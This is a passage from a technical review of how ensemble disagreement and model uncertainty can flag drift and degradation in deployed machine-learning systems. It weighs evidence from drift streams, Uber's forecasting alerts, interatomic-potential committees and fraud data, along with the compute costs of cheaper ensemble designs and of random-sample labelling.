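For classifiers, the method monitors total uncertainty rather than disagreement. Baier and colleagues chose uncertainty over tests on the inputs because an input can change in ways that don't matter to the model. To check this, they built two synthetic streams in which some changes affected the correct answers and others affected only the inputs. The uncertainty alarm detected every change that affected the correct answers and did not fire on the others. KSWIN, which tests each input feature separately, detected changes after an average of 66 inputs on one stream and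 50 on the other, compared with 133 and 247 for the uncertainty alarm, but it raised 17 and 11 false alarms.

The researchers created both kinds of change by altering the inputs, so every change left some trace in them. They acknowledge that the method cannot detect a change in the rule linking inputs to correct outputs if the inputs themselves stay the same.

They then tested ten real streams. The table covers the eight classification streams and gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. The evenly spaced schedule retrained as often as the uncertainty alarm did. The last column shows results for ADWIN applied to the model's actual errors, which requires a label for every input.

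| Stream | Retrainings | Never retrained | Evenly spaced | Uncertainty alarm | Error alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects, sudden temperature changes | 9 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.497 |
| Insects, gradual change | 4 | 0.052 | 0.211 | 0.242 | 0.251 |
| Insects, gradual and sudden | 22 | 0.292 | 0.483 | 0.522 | 0.516 |
| Insects, recurring change | 10 | 0.114 | 0.197 | 0.208 | 0.239 |
| Network attacks | 20 | 0.663 | 0.873 | 0.964 | 0.984 |
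| Gas sensors | 39 | 0.255 | 0.469 | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Electricity prices | 13 | 0.139 | 0.362 | 0.436 | 0.471 |
| Photographs of the Rialto Bridge | 14 | 0.534 | 0.561 | 0.583 | 0.600 |
| Average | | 0.313 | 0.454 | 0.494 | 0.505 |

The uncertainty alarm's average score was within about 0.01 of the error alarm's. Most of its advantage over never retraining came from retraining itself, rather than from its timing. An evenly spaced schedule raised the average score by 0.14, and timing the retraining by uncertainty added another 0.04. The schedule was given the alarm's number of retrainings, which a team without an alarm would have to guess. KSWIN, limited to the same number of retrainings, averaged 0.396, worse than the schedule.

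Retraining can also increase error. On the air pollution stream, one of the two regression streams, the average error was 1.17 without retraining and 1.15 when the uncertainty alarm triggered retraining. Evenly spaced retraining raised it to 1.23, and retraining triggered by the error alarm raised it to 1.39. On the other stream, bicycle rentals, the uncertainty alarm cut the error from 171 to 130, and evenly spaced retraining cut it to 145.

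The alarm works without labels, but retraining the model after an alarm requires them. The gas-sensor model was retrained 39 times, each time on 1% of the stream, so it used labels for up to 39% of its inputs.

Baier and colleagues treat the times of the real changes as unknown, so later labels confirmed that the models' predictions improved, but not that each alarm was correct. They did check that errors rose with uncertainty, by sorting each stream's inputs into ten groups by uncertainty. On the classification streams, the most uncertain group had the lowest accuracy. They left the network-attack stream out of this check because its entropy values were too skewed to divide into ten groups.

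### Does the choice of method matter?

Baier and colleagues used only dropout. Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, repeated the design on the same classification streams, except the network attacks, with five sources of uncertainty:

- the entropy of an ordinary network
- Monte Carlo dropout with 100 runs
- a deep ensemble of three networks
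- SWAG with 100 sampled networks
- activation shaping, which sets 60% of the activations in a late layer to zero before a single prediction

Every method used the entropy of the final prediction as its signal, so the study does not test disagreement on its own. Winter and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds. The table shows average scores over the seven streams.

| Method | Score without retraining | Score with alarms | Retrainings, all streams |
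|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.284 | 0.423 | 144 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.286 | 0.422 | 170 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.279 | 0.417 | 157 |
| SWAG | 0.293 | 0.426 | 167 |
| Activation shaping | 0.283 | 0.421 | 143 |

The choice of method hardly mattered. The averages with alarms differed by less than 0.01, while the standard deviation between seeds reached 0.04 on one stream. SWAG was clearly ahead on the gradual and recurring insect streams but well behind on the stream that combined gradual and sudden changes. The ensemble performed no better overall than the ordinary network, although it took more than twice as long to run.

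SWAG was also much better calibrated than the other methods on nearly every stream. Winter and colleagues had expected better calibration to help, but it didn't, probably because ADWIN compares a model's uncertainty only with the same model's recent uncertainty. A network that is always overconfident can still trigger an alarm when its confidence drops.

The scores measure detection only indirectly, because they also depend on how well each method predicts. To test the timing, Winter and colleagues compared retraining at SWAG's alarms with retraining the same number of times at even or random intervals. The average scores were 0.426 for the alarms, 0.411 for even spacing and 0.404 for random times. The alarms were clearly better for gas sensors, electricity prices and insects with sudden temperature changes, while even spacing was clearly better for the insect streams with recurring or mixed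 changes. Alarms and even spacing tied at 0.301 on the insect stream with only gradual change, perhaps because a slow change has no single best moment for retraining.

An operator would also have to tune the alarm. ADWIN's sensitivity setting defaults to 0.002 in a common software library, but Winter and colleagues used values from 0.1 for gas sensors down to 10⁻²⁰ for the bridge photographs. They chose settings such as the number of dropout runs by scores on the evaluation streams, so the results are somewhat optimistic. The approach can also use other ensembles. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) feeds the uncertainty of an ensemble of privacy-preserving networks to ADWIN or KSWIN.

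### Forecast intervals at Uber

A well-documented working system with Monte Carlo dropout uses it to prevent false alarms about something other than the model. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, describe a network that forecasts measurements of the company's services, such as the number of completed trips. Uber tracked millions of these metrics each day. The system raises an alert when the observed value falls outside the interval

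$$\hat y\pm1.96\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2}$$

Here ŷ is the forecast, η₁ is the standard deviation across a few hundred dropout runs, and η₂ is the network's typical error on held-out data. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 trips and the combined standard deviation is 50. The interval is then 902–1,098, so an observed value of 1,200 triggers an alert. If the dropout runs vary more on a holiday and the combined standard deviation rises to 150, the interval widens to 706–1,294 and the same value does not trigger an alert. An earlier forecasting model at Uber, which did not estimate uncertainty, had raised many false alerts on holidays.

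Zhu and Laptev tested the intervals on eight months of daily trips in eight cities. With dropout only in the final prediction network, the 95% intervals contained 78% of the true values. Adding dropout to the encoder, which turns the recent history into features, raised the share to 91%, and including η₂ raised it to 95%. The large gain from the encoder suggests that methods that put randomness only at the end of a network, such as Bayesian last layers, can miss much of its uncertainty. New Year's Eve had by far the highest uncertainty of the six holidays in the test period, and the company already knew it was the hardest day to forecast.

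Zhu and Laptev tested the alerts on 100 hand-labelled metrics, which Uber's article on the system describes as randomly selected. The system caught all 17 true anomalies with 81% precision, which corresponds to 21 alerts, four of them false. Over all metrics, precision was 4% better than with the previous method.

These labels confirm alerts about outages and unusual behaviour in the service, not about deterioration of the forecasting network. Engineers could mistake one for the other. If the network's forecasts became worse without varying more between dropout runs, the intervals would stay narrow, more normal values would fall outside them, and the on-call engineers would see more service alerts. Zhu and Laptev leave the use of uncertainty to debug the network itself to future work.

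### Committees of interatomic potentials

Simulations of molecules and materials need the forces on every atom at a very large number of time steps. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, calculates these forces accurately but slowly. Researchers therefore train neural networks, called interatomic potentials, to imitate it, and an ensemble of these is called a *committee*. Unlike a hospital or a bank, a simulation team can get a label at any time by running DFT on a doubtful arrangement of atoms.

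Behler proposed using disagreement in this way to estimate uncertainty and to train potentials during a simulation, according to the short history in *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025). *Direct Simulation of LiNi0.8Mn0.1Co0.1O2 Transport Properties* (2026), on a battery material, is a recent example. The researchers trained four potentials from different random seeds and ran simulations with one of them while raising the temperature from 1,000 to 2,000 K. They then scored 200 structures per round by the largest disagreement about the force on any atom i:

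$$\epsilon=\max_i\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert F_{m,i}-\bar F_i\rVert^2}$$

Structures with high scores went on to DFT calculations. Taking the maximum over atoms matters because an average could hide one atom with a badly wrong force.

*AiiDA-TrainsPot* (2025) flags structures on which the committee's disagreement exceeds a threshold, sends up to 1,000 of them per round to DFT by default, and retrains the committee. Each round, it also rescales the disagreement to match the errors on labeled structures. It stops when no structure exceeds the threshold or after a set number of rounds. The simulation package CP2K can print the disagreement during a run. As *The CP2K Program Package Made Simple* (2025) explains, it can also add an energy penalty when disagreement passes a threshold, which pushes the atoms back towards arrangements on which the members agree. The penalty keeps the run stable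 but is not part of the material's physics.

The loop that interrupts a run, retrains the potential and restarts the simulation is best documented for another signal, the extrapolation grade, which uses a single potential to measure how far an arrangement of atoms lies outside the training data. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review, reports a simulation of lithium at its melting temperature that needed only about 50 extra DFT calculations and never failed. In another test, raising the alarm threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of DFT calculations from 3,712 to 397, with some loss of accuracy. The same choice of threshold arises with committees. A team can't simply run DFT on demand for a simulation with thousands or millions of atoms, because the computation it requires grows faster than the number of atoms.

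Some teams log disagreement only as a check. *More converged, less accurate?* (2026), a study of water simulations, compared committees trained on four versions of the reference method and found similar disagreement for all of them. In simulations that treat the atomic nuclei quantum-mechanically, a few structures had high disagreement, above 500 meV/Å. The researchers took no action because these were a negligible share of the data, and they cited low errors on a test set to support this decision.

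### How many errors do committees miss?

The largest recent check suggests that committees miss many errors in predicted energy. In *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.229 between the disagreement among four potentials and their true errors on 3.76 million molecules that none of them had trained on.

They also used disagreement to flag unreliable predictions, defined as those with errors above 1.64 kcal/mol, which made up 40% of the total. They flagged the half of the molecules with the most disagreement. This classified 57.6% of all predictions correctly, whereas labelling every prediction reliable would have classified 60% correctly.

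That comparison is a little harsh, because a rule that always answers "reliable" catches no errors. The published figures imply that about 48% of flagged molecules had large errors, against 32% of the rest, so the alarm caught about 60% of the large errors. Flagging half of the molecules at random would have caught 50%, so disagreement helped only a little.

Mehdi and colleagues' own method, PROBE, trains a small classifier on the internal features of one potential to predict whether the error will be large. It was right for 71.6% of the molecules. PROBE had an advantage over the committee's alarm because it was trained on molecules with known errors. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which no single-model method consistently did better than ensembles.

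Choosing training data with PROBE also seemed to work better than choosing it by disagreement. After two rounds that each added a million molecules, the error fell by 16.2% with PROBE and 7.0% with disagreement. But Mehdi and colleagues ran each strategy once and did not compare them with random selection, so the test does not show how much disagreement helps in choosing data.

Ensemble disagreement can also fail on unfamiliar structures, where a team needs it most. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built four kinds of ensemble for carbon, each with 100 members. Depending on the kind, the members differed in their random starts, samples of the training data, dropout masks, or the point in one training run when they were saved. They then stretched and compressed crystals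 by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with DFT.

For graphene and graphite, the predictions were good near the normal atomic spacing. Under strong compression or stretching, the error grew, and in many cases the spread of the ensemble's predictions did not grow enough to match. For diamond, most DFT values lay outside the ensembles' one-standard-deviation range. Under stretching, the predicted energy levelled off instead of rising, yet the ensemble members still mostly agreed.

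The training data included 759 arrangements of diamond, but their atomic surroundings hardly overlapped with those in the stretched and compressed crystals. All four ensembles failed in the same way on these crystals, so a larger committee or a different source of variety would probably not have solved the problem. On familiar data, members with different random starts behaved much like snapshots from one training run, whereas Fort and colleagues had found a large difference between the two in image classifiers.

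Disagreement about forces may be a better signal than disagreement about energies. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, tested ordinary committees and ones that need less computation because their members share most of their network. On a standard set of small molecules, disagreement about energy correlated poorly with the true error for most molecules, while disagreement about forces did substantially better. Beck and colleagues still consider energy disagreement useful for monitoring a simulation, because large errors with low energy disagreement were rare, except in a variant of the shared-network committee whose members had overlapping training data. Their result is more favourable than that of Mehdi and colleagues, who tested only energies.

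### Fraud, credit and driving

For lending and fraud, the evidence on disagreement between models is mostly untested argument. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* lists disagreement as one of seven signals that a team could monitor while it waits for labels. It rates disagreement as moderately able to detect each type of shift, but the ratings are the author's judgment, and the experiments do not include disagreement. Besides the blind spot for changes that affect all the models alike, the paper notes that the signal can be delayed because retraining a comparison model can take weeks to months.

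The experiments used 590,540 online transactions over 182 days, with a logistic regression as the fraud model. The signals tested were the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of its inputs, and the model's uncertainty. As in Solozobov's test on Lending Club loans, none of these signals responded when only the labels changed, although relabelling frauds as legitimate cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% in the first month of monitoring to 0.2% in the fifth.

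Uncertainty does better in a second experiment, which added increasing noise to three inputs. The table compares the data with and without noise. The two signals range from 1 (no change since the reference month) to 0 (a large change). The F1 score measures the model's actual performance.

| Month | Noise | Input signal | Uncertainty signal | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 0.952 | 0.722 | 0.178 |
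| First | Yes | 0.000 | 0.717 | 0.179 |
| Fifth | No | 0.772 | 0.576 | 0.142 |
| Fifth | Yes | 0.000 | 0.397 | 0.123 |

In the first month, the noise did not hurt performance and the uncertainty signal hardly moved, but the input signal fell to its minimum. By the fifth month, both performance and the uncertainty signal had dropped. The paper counts the first month as a successful detection, but an operator who cares about accuracy would call it a false alarm. This is weak evidence for the uncertainty signal, because the fraud model was poor to begin with and the noise was artificial.

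*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the variance between dropout runs to predict when an automated driving system will misbehave. The method requires access to the network's design, because the engineer may have to add dropout layers.

### Checking the inputs that raised no alarm

A team that labels only flagged inputs can measure its false alarms but not its misses. Suppose a committee flags 100 of 10,000 structures, and DFT finds large errors in 80 of them, a precision of 80%. If 5% of the other 9,900 structures also have large errors, the committee has missed 495 and caught only 14% of all the structures with large errors. Running DFT on 200 unflagged structures chosen at random would reveal about ten of the misses.

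Few of these cases include such a check. Replays such as D3M's test on hospital records can measure performance on every batch because the outcomes are already known. Mehdi et al. and Kurniawan et al. had reference energies for every prediction, but they tested potentials on benchmarks, not during a simulation in use. The battery study and *AiiDA-TrainsPot* obtain labels for selected structures. Among the working systems, only Uber's has published results for cases both with and without an alert, and those alerts concerned the service. None of these accounts includes later labels confirming that rising disagreement had detected a live model's loss of accuracy.

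## What does the signal cost, and do cheaper versions keep it?

Measuring disagreement takes extra computation because each input needs several predictions. Comparing ensemble members on a 1% sample of requests adds only a few percent to daily computation, but most requests then get no warning of their own. More efficient ensembles reduce computation on all traffic, but some keep a deep ensemble's accuracy while losing much of its disagreement. Two studies found that BatchEnsemble matched a deep ensemble, but another found almost no disagreement among its members.

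### One million requests a day

Suppose a service answers one million requests a day, each with one pass through a single network. The table shows the load if the service also measures uncertainty. In the last column, the deployed network answers every request, and a random 1% of requests also go through the other ensemble members or sampled versions of the network.

| Method | Training runs per update | Copies of the weights stored | Passes a day, all traffic | Passes a day, 1% sample |
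|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy only | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | Not needed |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 5 | 5,000,000 | 1,040,000 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10 runs | 1 | 1 | 10,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| SWAG, 20 deviations, 30 networks | 1 | 22 | 30,000,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 | Slightly more than 1 | About 1,000,000 | Not needed |

The deployed network can serve as one of the five ensemble members, so sampling 10,000 requests adds four passes per request, or 40,000 in total. This increases the service's total passes by 4%. Dropout and SWAG take less compute to train than an ensemble but more to run, because they need more predictions per input.

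Dropout can take less compute than the table suggests. Layers before the first dropout layer give the same output on every run, so the system can compute them once. If dropout affects only the last third of the computation, ten runs take as much compute as four full passes. But when Uber applied dropout only at the end of the network, its forecast intervals missed far more true values.

A Bayesian last layer adds almost no computation, but its covariance can take a lot of memory. The last layer of a ResNet-18 takes 512 features as input, so a full covariance matrix for one class has 262,144 entries. Ten classes need 2.6 million entries, compared with 11.2 million weights in the whole network. A thousand classes would need 262 million, so a model with many classes needs a simpler covariance, such as a diagonal one.

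### What a sample misses

A 1% sample is large enough for a batch alarm. If two members normally disagree on 5% of inputs, the rate measured on 10,000 inputs has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, so a rise to 6% is more than four standard errors. The service can also log the sampled inputs and process them at night, when machines are idle, without delaying users' answers. Running a full five-member ensemble on every input requires either five times the hardware or five sequential passes while users wait.

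With sampling, only one member processes the other 990,000 requests, so the system cannot use disagreement between members to send doubtful cases to a person. Sampling also misses small problems. If one faulty camera sends 100 blurred images a day, the sample contains about one of them. Users get one network's answer, so they lose the accuracy gained by averaging the members.

### Upkeep

Each update of the deployed model requires repeating part of the computation. In Baier and colleagues' experiments, the alarm for the gas-sensor stream triggered 39 retrainings, which would have taken 195 training runs with a five-member ensemble. The team also has to reset the alarm threshold each time, but this takes little compute by comparison, since running 10,000 held-out inputs through five members takes only 50,000 passes.

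Some methods shorten training. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa, 2025) trains one parent network for 200 epochs, adds random noise to copies of its weights, and trains each copy for another 50 epochs. Ten members take 700 epochs instead of 2,000, and the measured time fell from 10.4 hours to 3.6. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 91.6% for a standard ensemble and 89.7% for a single network.

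The noisy ensemble lost most of the calibration gain, with a calibration error of 3.3%, compared with 2.1% for the standard ensemble and 3.8% for a single network. On CIFAR-100, it was worse calibrated than a single network. Members that share part of their training usually disagree less, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found for language models, so accuracy alone is not enough to judge such a shortcut. The method also doesn't reduce the computation needed for prediction, because all ten members still run on each input.

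### How cheaper ensembles share the work

Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, proposed the design whose members share a weight matrix W in each layer and rescale it with their own short vectors r_i and s_i. Member i never has to build its own matrix, because

$$\bigl(W\circ r_i s_i^{\top}\bigr)^{\top}x=\bigl(W^{\top}(x\circ r_i)\bigr)\circ s_i$$

The device multiplies the input x by r_i, applies the shared matrix and multiplies the result by s_i. To run M members, it makes M copies of each input and processes them all in one batch.

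In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the shared matrix takes 262,144 multiplications for each copy of the input, and the two vectors add 1,024. Four members therefore need about four times the arithmetic of one network. The time saved comes from hardware that can process a large batch almost as quickly as a small one. Wen and colleagues report that four members ran three times as fast as four separate networks and used a third of the memory. A service that already fills its processors with large batches should gain less speed but would still save the memory.

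Three other designs save in different places:

- A *snapshot ensemble* repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during one training run and saves the weights at each low point. Training costs the same as for one network, but every saved copy has to be stored and run.
- A *multi-input network* takes several inputs at once and has one output layer for each. In training, the inputs are unrelated, and each output layer learns to classify its own. In use, the engineer feeds the same input into every slot and gets several predictions from one pass. The design relies on spare capacity, since researchers have removed 70–80% of a network's connections without losing accuracy.
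- A *packed ensemble* splits each layer's channels into groups that never exchange information, so one wide network contains several narrow ones. A layer with 512 input and 512 output channels needs 262,144 weights for each position in its kernel. If the engineer doubles the width to 1,024 and splits it into four groups of 256, the four members together need the same 262,144.

*Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Thuy and Benoit, 2024) compares most of these designs on synthetic images of industrial parts. Thuy and Benoit trained small classifiers on 5,100 images of five parts, then ran them on images of ten parts that were not in the training data. The table gives costs relative to one network, and accuracy and negative log-likelihood for the five familiar parts.

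| Method | Training time | Prediction time | Parameters | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97.7% | 0.105 |
| Deep ensemble, 8 members | 8 | 8 | 8 | 98.5% | 0.044 |
| Snapshot ensemble, 8 members | 1 | 8 | 8 | 97.2% | 0.105 |
| BatchEnsemble, 8 members | 1.85 | About 1.5 | About 1.1 | 98.7% | 0.050 |
| Multi-input network, 3 members | 1.5 | About 1.15 | About 1 | 96.6% | 0.106 |

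BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble with a fraction of the computing resources, and its mutual information rose similarly on the unfamiliar parts. For the snapshot ensemble and the multi-input network, most of the added uncertainty came from individual members being less certain rather than from disagreement between them. In the snapshot ensemble, a few early copies disagreed with the rest, and the later ones were nearly alike.

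The deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble were about as accurate on familiar parts with four members as with eight, but they were worse at rejecting unfamiliar parts. With four members, accuracy among each ensemble's most certain predictions was 5 to 8 points lower. A team that chooses the number of members by accuracy on ordinary data may therefore choose too few for monitoring.

### Why do results for BatchEnsemble conflict?

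Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) also obtained favourable results in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, using five tabular datasets and two time series. To create a shift in the tabular data, they moved rows with extreme values of two important features from the training data to the test data.

On California house prices, the shift almost doubled the typical error of both BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble, from about 0.10 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The variance between members rose from 0.001 to 0.073 for BatchEnsemble and to 0.386 for the deep ensemble. Either rise would set off an alarm. On diabetes records, the shift barely changed the error, and the members of neither ensemble disagreed noticeably more. Disagreement rose clearly on only one of the three classification tables, and BatchEnsemble's was sometimes higher than the deep ensemble's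 and sometimes lower.

Zamyatin and colleagues, by contrast, found that BatchEnsemble's members made nearly identical predictions, even on heavily corrupted images. Sakai and colleagues found that a ten-member BatchEnsemble of ResNet-18s was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than one network, at 82.6% against 89.7%. The table shows how the studies of disagreement differ.

| | Tables (Blørstad and colleagues) | Industrial parts (Thuy and Benoit) | Photographs (Zamyatin and colleagues) | Digits (Zamyatin and colleagues) |
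|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Two layers of 32 units | LeNet-5, 80,865 parameters | ResNet-18, 11.2 million parameters | Three small hidden layers |
| Training examples | About 350 to 39,000 | 5,100 | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| Members | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Each member's own parameters, as a share of one network | 6–15% | About 1% | About 0.1% | About 2% |
| Starting values of r and s | Random signs, +1 or −1 | Random signs, +1 or −1 | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 | Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.5 |
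| Training epochs | 500 | 300 | 75 | Up to 75 |
| Weight decay | None | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Did members disagree? | Clearly on two of five shifts | Yes | Barely | Barely |

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks make it harder for members to differ because they reuse the same weights across an image. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the digit classifier, which has no convolutions. It doesn't explain the result on industrial parts either, since LeNet-5 is convolutional and its members did disagree.

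The share of parameters private to each member may affect how much the members disagree. Each member's private vectors amount to 6–15% of a whole network in the tabular networks but only about 0.1% in the ResNet-18, which leaves its members little room to differ. The digit classifier is again an exception, because its members had a larger private share than the LeNet-5 members and still agreed.

Wen and colleagues predicted that BatchEnsemble would do best with little training data or with networks much larger than the data require, because the weights then stay close to their starting values. In their tests with limited training data, its members disagreed about as much as separate networks did. But the ResNet-18 had more than 200 parameters per training image, LeNet-5 had 16, and the house-price network, whose members did disagree under shift, had about one parameter for every 12 rows.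 The number of parameters per example therefore does not explain which networks' members disagreed.

The starting values and the length of training are the remaining suspects, and both separate the favourable studies from the unfavourable one. With random signs, two members' weight matrices have a cosine similarity of about 0 before training. With normal values around 1, the expected similarity is roughly

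$$\frac{1}{(1+0.5^2)^2}=0.64$$

so the members are already much alike at the start. In the digit classifier, their similarity was about 1 after training. Zamyatin and colleagues themselves mainly blame network size and training time. No study has changed one of these factors at a time on the same data, so the explanation is unsettled. A team considering BatchEnsemble should start from random signs, then measure mutual information on clean data and on examples of the shifts it fears.

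### Distillation

Distillation trains a student network to imitate the predictions of a teacher that takes more compute to run. The usual way to distil an ensemble is to train one student on the members' average prediction, which discards their disagreement. An engineer can monitor the student's entropy, as with SWA, but cannot tell whether high entropy comes from uncertainty within each member or disagreement between them.

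One-to-one distillation keeps the members separate. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) follows a procedure by Mariet and colleagues in which each member of a BatchEnsemble learns to imitate a different network in a fully trained deep ensemble. The finished model is as small as any other BatchEnsemble, but the team has to train the whole deep ensemble first. Distillation therefore saves storage and prediction time but increases the total training compute.

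The students can only learn differences between the teachers that appear in their training data. All the teachers fit the training labels, so they mostly agree on the training inputs. Imitating the teachers doesn't require labels, so a team could also train the students on unlabelled inputs from live traffic, where the teachers differ more.

### A small model beside a large one

Another way to cut the cost is to make the second model small. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, pair a large image classifier with a "sidekick" that needs a tenth to a fifth as much computation. They add the two models' logits with learned weights:

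$$f_{\text{duo}}(x)=T_{\text{large}}\,f_{\text{large}}(x)+T_{\text{small}}\,f_{\text{small}}(x)$$

Fitting the two weights on labelled validation data takes seconds. If the sidekick doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero. In one pairing, the large model needs 15 billion operations per image and is 84.1% accurate on ImageNet, while the sidekick needs 1.6 billion and is 79.7% accurate. Running both takes about 11% more computation than running the large model alone. Across benchmarks that included shifted photographs and wildlife-camera images from new locations, duos were generally more accurate than the large model alone and better at separating right predictions from wrong ones.

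Zhou and colleagues tested the confidence of the combined prediction, not the disagreement between the two models. Baseline disagreement would be high, because models with accuracies of 84.1% and 79.7% must give different answers on at least 4.4% of images. However, the two models differ in design and training history, whereas copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to reach similar solutions.

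*Advancing the Calibration-Compute Frontier of LLM Classifiers via Asymmetric Duos* (Akturk, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that answer multiple-choice questions, pairing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. On a set of commonsense questions, the calibration error was 14.4% for the large model alone and 2.8% for the pair. An ensemble of two large models, which takes twice the compute of one, had an error of 10.4%.

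Most of the gain came from temperature scaling, which needs only one fitted constant and no extra passes. It cut the large model's error to 3.5% without the second model. The ensemble apparently was not temperature-scaled, so the comparison understates what it could do. Akturk and colleagues found that adding the second model improved the log-likelihood beyond temperature scaling in every test, usually by a small amount. A few hundred labelled examples were enough to fit the weights. The tests used ordinary questions, so they do not show how the pair behaves under shift.

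### Draft models

Large language models often run with a small *draft model* that proposes the next few words, which the large model then checks in one pass. This speeds up generation. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, use several drafts to estimate the large model's uncertainty. For K drafts with predictions q_k, average prediction q̄ and target prediction p, their estimate is

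$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p)=I(q_1,\dots,q_K)+\mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$$

The first term on the right is the mutual information among the drafts. The second measures how far the drafts, taken together, are from the large model. If two drafts both give 80/20 and the large model gives 50/50, the drafts' mutual information is zero but the second term is 0.19 nats. The estimate therefore catches some cases where the drafts agree with one another but differ from the model they are meant to represent.

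Park and colleagues trained six draft models, each on a different part of the answers generated by an 8-billion-parameter model. Random starting noise alone was not enough, because drafts trained on the same answers converged and almost stopped disagreeing. As the reference for "true" uncertainty, the researchers used the disagreement among three copies of the 8-billion-parameter model with random noise in their weights. Drafts with 3 billion parameters ranked words by uncertainty in nearly the same order as the reference (a rank correlation of 0.92), and training them cut the error of the estimate by 38%.

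The practical test was detecting wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The baseline, TokUR, runs three noisy copies of the large model. The cost column adds up the parameters used in every pass, so these three passes count as 24 billion.

| Method | Passes | Cost, billions of parameters | Cost relative to TokUR | AUROC for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokUR | 3 large | 24 | 1.00 | 78.2% |
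| Six drafts of 3 billion | 6 small, 1 large | 26 | 1.08 | 78.4% |
| Six drafts of 1 billion | 6 small, 1 large | 14 | 0.58 | 77.8% |

Another table in the same paper lists the compute for the 3-billion drafts as 0.75 of TokUR's, which matches the compute for the six drafts without the pass through the large model. Compared with generating an answer, which takes one pass through the large model, the six 1-billion drafts add 75% more compute and the six 3-billion drafts add 225%. Park and colleagues describe the overhead as negligible because a system with draft models already has them in memory, but this holds only if the system already runs all six.

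Training the drafts may not be worthwhile if the aim is only to catch wrong answers. Untrained 3-billion-parameter drafts had an AUROC of 78.5%, slightly higher than the trained ones, though the trained drafts gave better calibrated error probabilities. All the tests used one set of mathematics problems and no distribution shift. They show that draft models can imitate an uncertainty estimate that takes a lot of compute, but they don't show whether draft models can detect degradation.

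### A larger model or a second opinion on doubtful inputs

A team could use the ensemble's computation for a larger network instead. Abe and colleagues found that a wider network as accurate as an ensemble gave much the same improvement. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) compared the two options at equal computation, using two-member ensembles of image classifiers in five sizes from each of two families. Ensembles were more efficient than larger networks when the computation budget was large, and they improved results on out-of-distribution images more reliably.

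A *cascade* reduces the ensemble's compute by running the second member only when it could change the decision. Suppose the system accepts a prediction if its uncertainty is below a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. An input whose uncertainty is far from the threshold will probably get the same decision whatever the second member predicts, so the cascade runs the second member only on inputs within a window around the threshold. If the window covers the nearest 15% of inputs on each side, 30% of inputs need a second pass, and one million requests need 1.3 million passes.

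Xia and Bouganis measured the share of images that a system could accept while keeping the error rate on accepted images to 5%. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2 networks accepted about as many images as one larger EfficientNet-B4 and used less than 30% as many operations.

A cascade works well for warnings on individual inputs but poorly for a batch alarm. Inputs on which the first member is very confident never reach the second, so the cascade misses errors that a confident contradiction from the second would reveal. The disagreement rate among inputs that reach both members is also a poor guide to the rate over all traffic. A team with a cascade should still send a small random sample of traffic through both members.

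A larger network also has to run on every request, so doubling the size of the deployed model adds the equivalent of one million passes a day, 25 times as much computation as comparing five members on a 1% sample. Unlike the sampled comparison, which only provides a warning, the larger model improves answers for every user.

### Labelling a random sample

People can also check some of the answers. If a model's accuracy is p and they label n randomly chosen inputs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

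$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 labels and 90% accuracy, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 1.5 percentage points. Those labels are about as informative for a service with one million requests a day as for one with 20,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, and reducing it to 0.5 points takes 3,600.

Suppose the team knows the model's accuracy was 90% and raises an alarm when accuracy on 400 newly labeled examples is below 87.5%. If accuracy had not changed, the team would get a false alarm about 5% of the time. The alarm would go off about 92% of the time if accuracy had fallen to 85%, but only about 38% of the time if it had fallen to 88%.

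Labels measure accuracy directly, so they also reveal concept shift and mistakes that all ensemble members share. The margin of error of a label-based estimate is known, whereas the label-free estimates in earlier comparisons were typically off by two to seven points, with no reliable sign of when they were worst. But labeling 400 examples by hand at two minutes each takes about 13 hours, and a specialist reading medical scans may need much longer.

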